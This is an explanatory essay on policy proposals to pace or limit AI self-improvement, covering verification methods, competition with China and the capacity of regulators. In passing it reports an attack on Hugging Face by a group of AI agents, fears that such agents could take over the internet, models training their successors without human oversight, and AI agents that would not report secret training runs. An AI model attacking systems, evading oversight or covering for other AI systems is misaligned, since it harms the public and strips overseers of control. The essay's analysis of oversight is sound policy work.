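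Other people want to limit how much control AI has over research. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology considers how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A law that followed this approach might let AI write code and analyse results freely but require human approval before it started a training run. That would be easier to enforce than a limit on the share of research that AI does, because a company can change that share by redefining a task.

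Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, thinks a limit could be necessary soon. In Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026), he says models might train the next generation without human oversight "as early as next year" if nobody intervenes. He extrapolated from the share of research that Claude leads, so the date is very uncertain.

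### Preparing to slow down, or slowing down now

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, makes one of the most modest requests. It had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. They write that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world currently has no way to slow down together.

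OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Their endorsement is less surprising because the letter commits them to nothing, but it is still useful evidence that many people who build these systems expect automation to speed up soon.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, identify three claims in the letter's argument: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They aren't certain that the claims are right, so they recommend actions that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Sarma and colleagues at RAND similarly look for policies that perform well across a range of possible futures. Reporting how much research AI does would probably qualify, because it would be a small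 burden if progress slowed by itself, while a long ban would be a very large one.

Amodei goes further in his September essay and argues for slowing down now, though he says this doesn't mean halting training. He once thought a pause made little sense, since the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment. He changed his mind because of the recent acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with countries such as China. The second step needs help from governments, partly because some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without it.

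Nine days later, 22 political leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring countries together when models cross capability thresholds.

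Most of this would strengthen checks before release, not controls on training or internal use. The proposed institution could do more, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement isn't binding and doesn't define the thresholds. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that one of them, President Alexander Stubb of Finland, would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

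The Future of Life Institute called the leaders' statement an excellent first step but wanted much more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) urges governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers find out how to make it safe. Three groups that work on AI governance made a similar appeal in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Brakel's statement doesn't specify what the limit would cover. It might be as narrow as stopping agents from launching large training runs, or as broad as forbidding companies to use AI-written code, which would disrupt almost everything Anthropic does.

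US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. OpenAI believes fully autonomous self-improvement should wait until companies can do it safely. Both positions depend on a definition and on somebody to apply it. If OpenAI decides for itself when self-improvement has become safe, its position isn't an outside limit.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI in 2026, has argued against setting standards too early. In February he doubted that officials could design good rules for automated AI research, and thought bad rules might make companies less safe. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* he preferred to let companies write their own safety plans and have private auditors check compliance. He compared this with financial audits, whose fees he put at less than 0.10% of a public company's revenue on average.

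By November he supported laws to keep people in control of how AI develops its successors. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), which gives his personal views, warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous. Researchers have long done this, he writes, and a broad restriction could hold back medicine and economic growth. His position is therefore compatible with a rule against handing over control, but much less with a general speed limit.

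President Trump opposes slowing AI development. In September he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If that is true, an American slowdown that China ignored could be a historic mistake. Trump does not oppose every safety measure, however. His administration set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to China, and he signed the voluntary White House accord.

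### How an outsider could check a limit

Suppose a country agrees to stop all training runs above 10^26 operations. To check whether a company is complying, inspectors could start by comparing manufacturers' sales records with the number of chips in the company's data centres. If the company bought 60,000 chips and can show only 50,000, it has to explain where the others are. This works only if inspectors know about every purchase, and the records would not include smuggled chips or computers rented under another name.

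Electricity use is harder to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 50,000 busy chips use about 70 megawatts. If a company claims that most of its chips are idle but uses 65 megawatts, it is using them. Inspectors can't tell from the meter whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

Inspectors could require the company to declare what each group of chips is doing and then check a sample. For a training run, the company would save checkpoints and record the data it used between them. An inspector could pick two neighbouring checkpoints, load the first, repeat the declared training and see whether the result matched the second. If a run had 1,000 such segments and the company had lied about ten, an inspector who repeated 100 at random would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one lie. A 95% chance would require repeating about 260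 segments, which would take about 26% as much computation as the whole run.

The match would not be perfect, because large computations can produce slightly different results each time they are run. Inspectors would have to allow for these differences without leaving enough room for a company to hide other work. They would also need access to the weights and data, so they would have to work on secure computers inside the company.

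A limit on automated research is harder to check than a limit on large training runs, because forbidden research can look the same as permitted work. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, an inspector would have to know which model did each task and what the task was for. Job IDs like those in OpenAI's Control Room could help identify the model, but not the purpose of the task.

Employees who report secret training runs can fill some of these gaps. If 200 employees know about a run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If only 20 know, it falls to 18%. These figures are optimistic because they treat each employee's decision as independent, when one dismissal can frighten everyone. Automation also weakens this safeguard over time. A run that once needed 200 people may eventually need 20, and the AI agents that replace the others may not report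 anything.

#### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of AI research at Anthropic is the closest thing to a real test of this kind of inspection. METR estimated that in October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty.

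The estimates show why an exact trigger would be hard to apply. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, slightly below the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. The uncertainty in the estimates is much larger than that gap, so a regulator relying on this study couldn't tell whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

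Anthropic also redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, because it might have helped competitors. Sceptics complained that they could not judge the result, and some thought that spending on computing power explained much of the improvement. METR saw far more than any outsider had before, but readers still have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see.

Much simpler facts can also be hard to confirm. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed pre-training run. The delay itself is probably real, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. METR's embedded staff might be able to check the 14-day rule, but Anthropic's competitors and the Chinese government would probably want their own evidence.

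#### What remains undemonstrated

Sellitto accepts that a speed limit would need a way to verify compliance. Brakel wants countries to spend more on hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and the employees wrote in July that the technical tools for pacing don't yet exist. So the methods above are still mostly plans. Before a treaty could depend on them, researchers would have to show that they work on a full-size cluster whose owner is trying to cheat, and that inspectors can check a run without being able to steal the model. They would also need a reliable way to tell safety research from capabilities research. That distinction depends partly on the purpose of the research and may have no technical solution.

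Arms control offers some experience in checking whether rivals who don't trust each other are keeping their agreements. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends using that experience in a new UN process on verifying frontier AI. It also argues that a body with wider legitimacy than a group of democracies should be able to restrict the most dangerous systems. The comparison with arms control is limited because chips, unlike missiles, can switch within hours from a permitted use, such as running a chatbot, to training a forbidden model.

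### Rivals who don't comply

In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and its best researchers to its rivals. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin also thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. A national law solves much of this problem because it also binds domestic rivals, but it doesn't bind companies in China.

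ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones. A 90-day wait in every generation would delay American companies by at most about three months each time, so if Chinese companies kept their current speed, they would take the lead in the third generation.

ChinaTalk gives two reasons to expect a smaller loss. First, Chinese companies advance partly by using American companies' models, published ideas and proven methods. Without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, so they would probably slow down as they caught up and had less to copy. Second, each step forward takes several times as much computation as the last, so a cut in computing power sets a company back less than one might expect. If a generation needs ten times the computation of the one before, a company that gave up half its computing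 power would fall only about 30% of a generation behind. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it.

This is a good reply to the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead, although it depends on rough estimates of how much Chinese companies copy. The same calculation weakens the case for a compute cap, because a cap that barely slows progress would gain little time.

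ChinaTalk finds that longer delays before release would better protect the lead over Chinese companies, since they would have fewer new models to learn from. But these delays don't slow development, and they would lengthen the period of internal use.

Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. That could allow American companies to slow down, but it makes an agreement with China harder to reach. According to Alberto, the state-run Global Times described his September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. Brakel wants to work towards a deal that includes both countries.

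Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, proposes an international body to set AI standards, modeled on the bodies that govern global finance. Such a body couldn't impose a pause, but it could develop tests and definitions that a later agreement would need.

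### Secrets, incumbents and delayed benefits

Inspectors would see valuable secrets, and a leak could spread the methods that a limit is supposed to slow down. The usual answer is to let inspectors see everything but publish only their conclusions. That protects the company, but METR's study shows that it also keeps outsiders from checking the inspectors' reasoning. A second inspection team with the same access could help, since the public would have two independent judgements to compare.

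Rules can also help the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules only rich companies can afford let those companies keep others out. This objection applies most to licences. A $5 million application would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 25% to the cost of a $20 million run. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier helps companies that are behind, because they don't have to wait. A cap could also help smaller companies, by stopping the leaders from using their greater wealth to train larger models.

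A serious pause would postpone some of the benefits that Fist and Khan mention, which include new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. Rodriguez replies that people could go on using today's models, which could still transform science and medicine. This reply is strong for benefits that depend on wider use of AI, but weak for any cure that only a more capable model could find. Amodei's waiting period would delay fewer benefits than a pause, because it restricts what a new model can do for AI research and would let a hospital or a biology laboratory use the model in the meantime.

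### Regulators without enough expertise

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. An official could use a veto over training to help a favoured company or punish a critic. A law could reduce this danger by requiring written reasons, setting a deadline and letting the company appeal to a court. Each safeguard also slows the regulator down, so the law would have to let officials briefly suspend a training run during the appeal.

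Officials may also know too little to use their powers well. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has only a small fraction of the companies' resources; ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a September discussion of pacing, mentions a figure of $10 million. Nathan Lambert, one of the speakers, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which would complicate any rule that applies only to frontier models. Governments could hire private auditors, as Ball suggests, or rely on embedded evaluators, but they would still need enough expertise to notice a bad audit.

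Legislation may also be too slow. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change completely in that time. In September he worried that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. If he is right, a law written from scratch would come too late, which is the best argument for preparing the tools before anyone agrees on when to use them.

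A licence requires the most from a regulator, because officials have to decide whether a particular training run is safe enough. A compute threshold requires people who can count chips and check records, and someone has to keep updating the threshold. With a fixed waiting period, the regulator only has to judge whether the model is new enough to count and whether the company has used it for forbidden research, not whether the model is dangerous. That makes a waiting period a better first rule for an inexperienced agency, even though 60 days may be too short for a dangerous model and unnecessary for a safe one.
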